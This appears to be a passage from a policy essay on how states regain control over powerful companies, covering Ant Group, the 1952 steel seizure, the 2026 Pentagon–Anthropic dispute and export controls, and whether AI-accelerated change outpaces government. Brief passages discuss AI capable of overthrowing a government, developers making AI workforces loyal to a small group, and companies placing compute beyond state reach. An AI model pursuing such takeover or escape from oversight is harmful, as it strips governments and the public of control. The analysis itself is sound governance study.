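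Restructuring Ant took much longer than stopping its share sale. In April 2021 the central bank told Ant to become a financial holding company, which would put the whole group under the bank's supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023, when his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6%. Regulators fined the company 7.1 billion yuan that July and said most of its problems had been corrected.

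The 30% rule addressed a real danger, because a lender that risks almost none of its own money has little reason to refuse bad loans. But the regulators had tolerated the arrangement for years and acted ten days after Ma's speech. Many observers therefore concluded that they were also punishing him, though no independent court in China tested that suspicion.

### The steel mills

An American court tested a fast takeover in 1952. During the Korean War, steelworkers planned a strike for April 9, and the companies refused to raise wages unless the government let them raise prices. On the evening of April 8, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government.

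No statute authorized Truman's seizure of the steel mills. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize companies in labor disputes and decided against it. Truman argued that the Constitution gave him the power to keep an army at war supplied with steel. He also invited Congress to overrule or support him, and it did neither.

The Supreme Court ruled against the president by six votes to three on June 2, 55 days after the seizure. The majority found that neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution gave him the power to do it. The workers went on strike at once and stayed out for 53 days.

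### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024 and awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That fall it asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's name for the secretary of defense), gave Anthropic three days to agree. If the company refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

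Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal findings on March 3. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo dated March 2, three days after the public announcement.

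The Pentagon argued publicly that a supplier must not decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". According to the memo, Anthropic might also disable or alter its model during an operation. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a milder argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he thinks the military faces too much uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

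Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. But he argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two procurement laws. The first lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an adversary might sabotage those systems. The second, passed in 2018, also deals with supply chain security. Companies challenge decisions under that law directly in a federal appeals court in Washington.

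In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's order and the first label on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On August 27 she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, without first giving the company a chance to respond. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The official who called Anthropic "hostile" in the memo had emailed Amodei two days later about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

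Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's broadest claim, which relied partly on the steel case, that the president had no power to give his order.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second label. In April it refused to suspend the label. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld the label two to one. During oral argument in May, the two judges in the majority had stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That reasoning would apply to every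 AI developer. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now know less about what could get them excluded.

After these rulings, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but other agencies could not carry out the president's wider ban. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major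 cases since 2018.

### Export controls and early access to models

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

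The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The government said it had acted for national security reasons. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the government never explained the problem to the company.

Earlier that month Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order was meant to let security agencies examine systems with strong hacking abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that compliance was voluntary and that the order gave the government no authority to block a launch.

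Olaizola Rosenblat, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), thought the order created a workable structure but should have made participation mandatory. Heath, in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and can be sued over the result.

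The export controls made the order much less voluntary in practice. After Anthropic lost two products overnight, other developers had good reason to agree to government requests. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system.

Officials finished the detailed rules for early access in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October outsiders still did not know which models the rules covered. The advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued for information in September, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release any information.

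### What made speed possible

| Case | Legal power | What the state took | Time to act | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads, 1917 | Army funding act of 1916 | Direction of the railroads | 2 days from the announcement | 26 months |
| US banks, 1933 | Trading with the Enemy Act, then a new statute | The decision on which banks could open | 2 days from the inauguration | 1 week for the first banks |
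| Northern Rock, 2008 | New statute | Ownership | 5 days from the announcement | Almost 4 years |
| Steel mills, 1952 | None | Possession of the mills | Hours from the announcement | 55 days |
| Ant Group, 2020 | Stock exchange rules | The share sale, later the founder's control | 10 days from Ma's speech | Restructuring until 2023 |
| Anthropic labels, 2026 | Two procurement laws | Anthropic's government business | 3 days from the ultimatum | Court suspended one after 27 days; the other still in force in November |
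| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Export control rules | The decision on who could use the models | Same day | 18 days |

Nearly all of these governments used an existing law, often one written for another purpose. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act for a war, and the older of the two procurement laws dealt with sabotage by adversaries. The exception was Northern Rock, for which Britain passed a new law, but a British government with a majority in Parliament can do that in a few days. Truman had neither a law to use nor a legislature willing to pass one, and he lost in court.

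One person or agency could also give the order. The Russian state's seizure of Yukos's main business, which took 14 months, likewise needed no vote in parliament. By contrast, both chambers of Congress supported the railroad bills of the 1880s in principle but could not agree on them.

The third condition was an asset within the government's reach. Tracks and steel mills cannot leave the country. Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, so the company could turn it off within hours of an order. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone could have kept a copy and run it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only at certain chokepoints.

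These governments also needed little work from their own staff. Closing a bank or stopping a share sale takes an order and someone to check that the company obeys it. When the state ran something itself, as with the railroads, it kept the people who already knew how to run it. Restructuring a company takes longer, as Ant's case showed.

The short times in the table also can't be compared with the decades in the earlier cases, because they are measured from a decision, an announcement or a crisis, while a delay is measured from when the company first holds state-like power. Roosevelt closed the banks two days after taking office, but that was 38 years after the government had turned to J. P. Morgan for gold. Wilson took over an industry that the federal government had been learning to regulate for three decades. The fast cases show that the decision and capacity delays can almost disappear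 in an emergency. They are weaker evidence about how long recognition takes, because a war or a bank run is hard to overlook.

In the AI cases, by contrast, the government intervened before developers clearly held quasi-sovereign power. But an 18-day suspension falls well short of lasting control.

### What speed cost

A government that acts within days has little time to find out what its order will do. The June 12 directive was about foreigners, but Americans lost access too. Agencies began removing Claude within hours of the president's February post. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The court's suspension a month later could not undo all of this.

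Lin's suspension and the steel decision also show that courts can act quickly. The government spent years in court against Standard Oil, but a company that asks a judge to stop an order can get an answer in weeks. This speed protects companies from unlawful seizures, but it also means that a government without solid legal grounds may lose control of a company almost as fast as it gained it.

Fast action leaves voters and legislators little say, so in these cases the legislature followed up with its own laws. In 1918, Congress set compensation and an end date for a takeover that had already happened, and in 1933 it approved the bank closures three days later. Britain's 2008 powers expired after a year, and Parliament replaced them with a permanent law that it had more time to debate. A vote after a takeover is worth less than one before it, because members who object can no longer prevent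 it. But the government still has to defend what it did, and has to do so again if there is a deadline.

Congress agreed to a power to exclude dangerous suppliers, but its passage of a statute in 2010 or 2018 is much weaker consent to using that power against an American AI developer in 2026. Few members probably imagined a dispute over a company's terms of service.

Secrecy weakens consent further. The government backed the early-access rules, but the public cannot know which models they cover or who makes the decisions. There may be good reasons to hide the exact tests for hacking ability, since publishing them could help someone cheat, but those reasons do not explain why the rules' scope and decision-makers are secret. The agreement that AI executives signed at the White House on September 29 was public, but nobody could enforce it. Duball describes it as only self-regulation in *White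 House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### Does removing a company's own limits count as reclamation?

The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from supplying a product, while the Pentagon tried to make it supply one with fewer limits. The Pentagon's effort can also count as reclamation, even though most people who want governments to control AI companies want those companies to be more careful.

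A state can regain control by ending a company's power to refuse service. The common-carrier rule took away a railroad's right to refuse customers, and Elon Musk's control over Starlink in Ukraine was troubling because a private owner could refuse an army. If an AI company could really veto military operations, a law ending that veto would also count as the state regaining control, whatever one thought of the operations.

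Hegseth's description does not fit the facts well, however. Anthropic's limits were terms in a contract, and the company had no technical way to enforce them or even to see how the Pentagon used its model. Hegseth also told the company that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. Since the Pentagon could buy from them instead, Anthropic had no veto and little state-like power for the government to take back.

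Excluding Anthropic did not give the government any power over Claude either. The company kept its model and its two restrictions, and the Pentagon lost a supplier. The Defense Production Act could have forced Anthropic to provide Claude on the government's terms. Hegseth threatened to use it but did not.

What the state does with the power it gains also matters. A common carrier's duty benefits everyone who wants to ship something, whereas dropping the company's ban on mass surveillance would have benefited the government, possibly at the expense of the people it governs. The Pentagon says that it asked only for lawful uses and that Congress should set the limits on surveillance. That is a strong argument where the law is up to date, but Amodei objected that surveillance law is not. If he is right, removing the company's limit would have left no effective limit.

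Both kinds of action can count as reclamation if the company held a kind of power that belongs to a state and if public rules govern that power afterward. The June export controls meet the first condition only in part, because other developers had their own models, and they fail the second because nobody published the rules. The label on Anthropic does not meet the first condition. Neither is a good example of public reclamation, though the export controls show how quickly the American government could make a leading AI company withdraw its best models.

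## The argument that faster change defeats slow reclamation

Britain and the United States took 31 to 45 years to gain lasting control over powerful companies, even though governments have seized banks and railroads within days. If technology changed much faster than it did in those decades, an equally long delay would leave a state much further behind. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

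1. AI may pack decades of technological change into a few calendar years.
2. Private power grows with that change.
3. The time a state needs to regain control is largely fixed in calendar years.
4. So more change happens, and private power grows further, before the state regains control.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it is only about how far behind the state would be, not whether it could still catch up. The premises can also be partly true. For example, if technology sped up tenfold and governments sped up threefold, the state would fall behind, but by much less than the argument suggests.

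### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries, inventions and conflicts of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, pilots first fly nonstop across the Pacific in late 1925, and astronauts land on the Moon in mid-1929. Scientists discover nuclear fission in 1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led them to a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

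If everything had sped up equally, the same history would have taken less time. But people cannot think, argue or learn ten times as fast, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this mismatch "asymmetric acceleration". They illustrate it by imagining the century at its normal length but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of the usual time. People would have to make the same decisions about nuclear weapons or new medicines with far less time to understand them.

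The case that this could really happen starts with a simple model of research:

*growth rate of technology = constant × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4*

*S* is the total research effort and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent 0.75 means that doubling the effort less than doubles progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Dividing by *A* means that progress gets harder as the easy ideas run out.

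For technology to grow ten times as fast, research effort must first rise about 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is 10. It must then grow by about 40% a year, or about 29-fold over ten years, to make up for ideas getting harder to find. The total increase is roughly 600-fold. In the most conservative scenario that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it has caught up with human research effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. That decade starts only after AI research effort has caught up, possibly a few years after.

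The need for experiments could shrink that seemingly huge margin. A drug trial that has to follow patients for two years will take at least that long, however many researchers work on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. They add that average progress could be very fast even if medicine stood still, as long as fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced quickly enough.

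MacAskill and Moorhouse include a stronger objection in a footnote. They describe an alternative model, which they credit to Phil Trammell, in which each additional researcher contributes less than the last because many experiments must run one after another. In this model, a ten million-fold increase in research effort makes technology grow only about 13 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that on this model their case "no longer seems clear". A tenfold speed-up is therefore a serious possibility, but it depends heavily on how much research can be done without waiting for physical processes.

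### From invention to use

The best-known opponents of this premise are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they accept that AI may improve quickly but expect society to change slowly, because an invention has to pass through several stages before it has much effect. Developers have to turn a model into a useful product, people then have to learn to use it, and organizations and laws may have to change. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

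In a World Bank presentation on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between *deployment*, when a technology becomes available, and *diffusion*, when people come to rely on it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

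Such a barrier can also disappear quickly. OpenAI changed ChatGPT to choose a model automatically, so users didn't have to learn anything, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that the use of thinking models then rose dramatically. Hospitals and courts can't change their procedures that easily, so the argument from slow diffusion is still a good one for much of the economy.

This argument is weaker when applied to private power, because some kinds of power do not require wide use. *AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) points out that an attacker can do harm with a new capability without waiting for organizations to adopt it. A company can also use its best model for its own research without selling it to anyone. Slow diffusion would delay a company's control over infrastructure that a government needs, since officials would first have to rebuild their services around its models.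 It would delay a company much less if the company wanted to break into other people's computers.

The two camps disagree most about AI systems that improve themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think that limits outside the technology would remain however a system changed its own design. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their original essay, notes that they consider the usual idea of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, incoherent. But they concede in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. METR found that AI had probably helped double the pace of progress at Anthropic. This is well short of recursive self-improvement, but it makes the concession more important than it was when they wrote it.

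### Forecasts from one year to several decades

Forecasters disagree about when AI will be able to replace human researchers and professionals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of AI experts, "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction, and the general public, conducted from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The survey asked when most of its panelists would agree that *artificial general intelligence* exists, meaning a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs at most five times as much as the human labor. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and expected it in 2050 if it did. Experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

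Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces a November debate between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil saw around a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance at over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027, because automated AI research would compress so much progress into a single year.

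*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development down.

The forecasts are of different events, so they disagree a little less than the dates suggest. Erdil can give a 20% chance to an explosion before 2029 and still have a median of 2040 for full automation. The panel also made its forecasts before the autumn's advances, and it had already underestimated how quickly one measure would rise. METR estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% success. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the three groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a model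 that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Panelists who also answered in 2025 had raised their expectations too. In 2026 experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, and another 35% that it would matter more, on the scale of agriculture or even the rise of humans. So most experts expect large effects within 14 years, even though their typical date for general intelligence is 2050.

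Even the experts' median date, 2050, is only 24 years after 2026. A government that moved at the old British or American pace would have passed its first law by then but would not yet have gained control. By Patel's date, it would probably not have passed even the first law. It would have somewhat more time if AI companies do not yet hold quasi-sovereign power, because the delay would then start later than 2026.

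None of these dates is a forecast of the speed-up factor. People who agree on how fast AI research will go can still disagree about its effects on everything else. METR (2025) found that some people expected faster AI research to transform the economy while others doubted it, so it ran a small pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters to locate the disagreements. Patel (2026) accepts part of the skeptics' case. Replying to a reader who saw no such gains at work, Patel agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity.

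### Does private power grow with the technology?

Technological change can weaken a powerful company as well as strengthen it. Standard Oil lost much of its market share to new rivals before the Supreme Court ordered its break-up. If technology had changed ten times as much in those years, the company's dominance might have ended before the Court ruled.

AI companies have close rivals too. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by a few months at most. If a leading developer refused to serve a government or raised its price sharply, the government could switch to a competitor or run an open-weight model itself.

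But a lead of a few months could matter much more if technology sped up. When *s* is 10, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of change at the earlier pace. A model that far behind may be a poor substitute in a contest such as cyberwarfare, where the better system wins. Rivals would have to shorten their lag in calendar time to stay as close as they are now.

Computing power may also become more concentrated. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) reports a conversation with the analyst Dylan Patel about why those two companies are on track to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years. The companies earn more from each chip than their competitors do, so they can outbid them. Training large models also gets cheaper per user as a company grows, and if AI systems keep learning or improve their successors, whoever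 already has the best system would gain a further advantage. The two speakers could not settle whether anything would counter these forces.

*The closing window for AI governance*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), adds a political reason. Power in a human organization is distributed because employees can refuse orders, but a developer could make every AI worker loyal to the same small group. CFG is mainly worried about coups and power inside governments, but a company that replaced most of its staff with AI would also have fewer people who could object.

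So faster change increases private power if it widens the leader's advantage, and reduces it if rivals can copy each advance quickly. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, since AI models were close in capability but computing power was becoming concentrated. Governments can influence which effect is stronger. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centers and the most important parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

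Some danger remains under competition, because several companies could together control something a government needs, even if none could alone. The government could still use their rivalry to bargain with them, unless they agreed on terms or all refused the same request.

### Why the delay might stay the same

The historical cases suggest that better communications do little for the speed of reclamation. Three more recent examples of slow government come from *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, notes on how quickly Western governments respond to new technologies that the pseudonymous writer Gwern made in June 2013:

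| Technology | Starting point | Government response | Gwern's estimate of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second | Possible from 1998, large from 2005 | No American legislation by 2013 | More than 5 years |
| Self-driving cars | Several cars finish a desert race in 2005 | Nevada passes the first law in 2011 | More than 6 years |
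| Hacking | People trick telephone networks into free calls from the mid-1960s | Federal laws in the mid-1980s, a major police operation in 1990 | About 30 years |

Gwern concludes that governments respond at roughly the pace of political cycles. AI could therefore develop over five years or more without meaningful political control, especially if it made no obvious mistakes. On this view, even a fairly gradual rise of AI would be "fast" for a government.

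Three hand-picked technologies cannot establish a general rule, and the estimates are rough. The period from the mid-1960s to 1990 is about 25 years, not 30, and the federal laws came even sooner. The self-driving laws permitted little and mostly left open who would pay for an accident. These lags also measure how long states took to regulate a technology, not how long they took to regain power from a company. If anything, regulating a technology should be faster, because there may be no single powerful opponent.

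Legal scholars call the general difficulty the *pacing problem*. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. As a result, some activities are governed by old rules that no longer fit them, and others have no rules at all.

Much of the delay comes from elections, court cases and lawmaking, which nobody can easily speed up. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years, and at *s* = 10 that interval contains 20 years' worth of change. The Standard Oil case was in court for four and a half years, which would contain 45 years' worth. According to CFG, the European Union took over three years to pass its AI Act, and the act will be difficult to amend. The time taken to pass it would contain more than 30 years' worth of change.

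Even small procedures can cause delays in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the American approval of the first COVID-19 vaccine in 2020. A Food and Drug Administration advisory committee met almost a month after Pfizer and BioNTech announced their trial results, probably in part because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

Procedure is only one cause of the delay. Several modest measures, including transparency requirements for developers, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, have support both from people who consider AI a normal technology and from people who don't. Yet Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action on them by May 2026. They blame a government in which too many people can block a decision. Failure to recognize the problem was not the main obstacle to these measures, so a government that understood AI better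 might still have taken just as long.

### Earlier crises and faster governments

If a certain amount of technological change brings on a crisis, faster change will bring it on sooner. High-frequency trading became common in 2005, and in the flash crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. If trading technology and its use had developed ten times as fast, the crash might have come after six months instead of five years.

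The government also responded quickly to the flash crash. On June 10, five weeks later, the Securities and Exchange Commission published new rules that required exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by at least 10% within five minutes. Exchanges already had *circuit breakers* of this sort, but those applied to the whole market and were triggered only when a share index fell by 10%. In the crash, the index had fallen by 9.16%. The commission had little to invent because it already had legal authority and a tool it could adjust.

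A circuit breaker is also an automatic rule of the kind Friedman preferred, because falling prices trigger the pause without a vote. A similar rule for AI companies would be harder to write, since a price is much easier to measure than a dangerous capability. The 2010 rules covered only some securities and didn't settle the wider debate about high-frequency trading, which continued for years.

An early crisis helps only if people can see it. A company could gain power without a crash or scandal, as Standard Oil largely did, and then faster technology would not make anyone notice sooner. Carvão and colleagues mention a related problem, the *Collingridge dilemma*. Early in a technology's life, governments can still change its course but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it and it is hard to change. Faster change lets governments learn the effects sooner, but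 it may also leave them less time to act before people depend on the technology.

AI could also speed up the government's own work. US federal and state legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills in a few years, and many policymakers and analysts already use commercial language models to interpret and even score them. Carvão and colleagues built a more systematic tool that rates how strongly a proposal emphasizes each of five goals, such as national security, civil rights or antitrust. With it, legislative staff comparing a hundred bills could find the relevant ones much faster.

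These tools are fast, but their limits matter just as much. The commercial models give different answers depending on how a question is worded, and users can rarely see which values those answers depend on. Carvão and colleagues disclose their assumptions, but their tool measures what a bill emphasizes, not whether it would work, and it cannot make two chambers agree. AI is likely to be more useful for building capacity, for example by checking a company's records or testing its systems, than for ending a political dispute.

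Both regulators and companies would have AI. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, competition in legal services is so strong that productivity gains tend to feed an arms race instead of benefiting society. If a regulator could write an order in a day and the company could write a thousand-page challenge overnight, the judge might need longer than before to rule.

Slow diffusion weakens this reply further. If organizations take years to adopt AI, government offices will probably be among the slower ones because of their purchasing rules and old computer systems. It is therefore hard to argue both that slow diffusion will limit private power and that AI will quickly make governments much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove such obstacles before rapid change begins. They think AI advisers might help significantly, but that human thought and institutional schedules would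 still limit how fast officials could make good decisions.

### The arithmetic of compression

Britain took 16 years after the Battle of Plassey to pass its first statute to control the East India Company. If change were ten times faster (*s* = 10), a delay of that length would contain 160 years' worth of change (*s* × *D*). A government would have to act within about 19 months to face only 16 years' worth, as Parliament did.

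However, the delay might not stay at 16 years. Suppose a state normally needs 16 years to gain effective control, of which recognition takes 8, decision 4, and capacity and contest together 4. This invented timeline is quicker than any of the British and American cases. The table shows what happens at *s* = 10 if parts of the delay become shorter.

| What speeds up | Recognition | Decision | Capacity and contest | Total delay | Change during the delay |
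|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 years | 4 years | 4 years | 16 years | 160 years' worth |
| Recognition, tenfold | 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 8.8 years | 88 years' worth |
| Recognition tenfold, the rest fourfold | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 years | 28 years' worth |
| Everything tenfold | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 years | 16 years' worth |

In the second row, crises arrive in a tenth of the time, but the government works at its usual speed. Even if it recognized the problem instantly, the remaining steps would still take 8 years, during which 80 years' worth of change would occur. As recognition gets faster, these steps soon account for almost all of the delay, so recognizing the problem even sooner hardly shortens the total.

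If AI also let the government decide, build capacity and win its disputes four times as fast, the total would fall to 2.8 years. That would be a very large improvement by historical standards, but the state would still be further behind than it used to be, because 28 years' worth of change would happen before it regained control, instead of 16. It would keep up completely only if every part of the process became ten times as fast.

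Real cases look worse, because recognition was often a smaller share of the delay. Recognition took about 9 of the 45 years the United States needed to control its railroads. If that stage alone had been ten times faster, the delay would still have been almost 37 years. Much therefore depends on whether AI can shorten the years after the first law, when governments were building agencies and fighting in court.

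A smaller speed-up changes the result substantially. At *s* = 2, the 16-year delay contains 32 years' worth of change, and a government that became twice as fast would fall no further behind. METR's estimate for Anthropic was also about a factor of two, but it covered one company's AI models rather than technology as a whole.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula assumes that technology speeds up at the start of the delay and keeps the same pace until the end. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for a century of progress in one decade, but the 160 years' worth in the example would require that tenfold pace to last 16 years, six longer than they claim. The speed-up could also begin partway through the delay. A state that had already spent 12 of its 16 years would face only four years at the tenfold pace, for a total of 12 + 40 = 52 years' worth of change. This reduction is a strong reason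 to get laws and agencies ready early.

"Years' worth of change" is also an average across different fields. Ten years' worth of progress in mathematics may add little to a company's power over a government, while one year's worth in hacking could add a lot, but the formula counts a year's worth of progress the same in either field. It also leaves out competition, so it cannot predict whether a company would have gained power after 28 years' worth of change or lost it to rivals.

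Even after seven years of inquiries, Parliament passed a Regulating Act too weak to control the East India Company. A legislature that decided ten times as fast might make more mistakes of this kind, and each would lengthen the later parts of the delay. The table leaves out this effect because it treats the parts as independent.

The argument's largest omission is that governments may be able to change *s* itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a compressed century only if nobody agrees to slow AI down. Reducing *s* from 10 to 5 halves the change that happens during a given delay, which has the same effect as making the government twice as fast. An 18-day suspension of one company's models, like the one in June 2026, would hardly affect *s*, because the company's rivals could continue their work. A lasting slowdown would need rules for every leading developer, including those in China. Patel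 reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo, who disagree about how soon an intelligence explosion might come, agree that if a global treaty might be necessary, the United States should stop antagonizing China.

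## Whether a state that acts late could still take control

A slow government lets harm continue for longer, but it loses the chance to take control only if the company becomes entrenched first, meaning that nobody can undo its power without unacceptable losses. Suppose a company gains quasi-sovereign power in 2030 and could entrench itself by 2036. A government that needs 5 years to gain effective control would be in time, but one that needs 31 years, as Britain did with the East India Company, would be 25 years too late. If the company never gains the means to entrench itself, the slower government would still take control in 2061.

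A company can become entrenched because it can resist the state by force or because the country cannot do without it. In the second case, a government might not dare to close a company that runs its payment system and air defenses, even if it had every legal right to.

### What kept late action possible

In 1803 the East India Company had about twice as many soldiers as the British Army, but its soldiers were in India, while its directors and most of its shareholders were in Britain, within reach of the courts. The Company also needed things only the British state could supply, such as charter renewals, the loan of 1773 and naval help. In January 1757, less than six months before Plassey, a Royal Navy squadron helped Robert Clive's troops retake Calcutta. The Company became more dependent on the state after 1833, because it could no longer trade and lived on Indian taxes that it collected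 in trust for the Crown.

The later companies were just as easy for states to reach. Railroads could not move their tracks. Standard Oil moved its legal home to New Jersey, but it still needed American courts to enforce its contracts. J. P. Morgan's firm needed legal permission to take deposits, and gave up half its business to keep that permission. Yukos won a court order in Texas, but its oil fields were in Russia.

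Other people could also run what the state took. In 1858 the new India department kept the East India Company's staff, and in 1917 the railroads' crews went on driving the trains. Some of the Company's soldiers openly objected to the transfer, and the government let them leave.

### What an AI developer still needs from the state

Data centers are the nearest equivalent of railroad tracks. They are large buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity, so a government can find them and cut off their power without understanding the models inside. The main drawback is that the same buildings may run other companies' services and the government's own. If a developer rents computers in several countries, each government can switch off only some of them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading company might one day build on the high seas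 or in space, where its legal position would be unclear.

An AI developer's staff have to obey the law, and they can refuse their employer's orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that AI researchers form a "union of concerned computer scientists" that would refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. They add that researchers will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs. Investigators would then also have fewer potential witnesses inside the company.

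An export order worked within a day in June 2026, but it covered only foreigners. Such an order would do much less against a company that let only its American staff use a model and did not sell it.

Model weights, the numbers that make a model work, have no historical counterpart, because an owner can copy them. A government could seize a copy and run the model itself. But the company could send a copy abroad, and officials could never be sure they had found every copy. A stolen or hidden copy is of limited use without thousands of chips, so controlling data centers still matters more than having the file.

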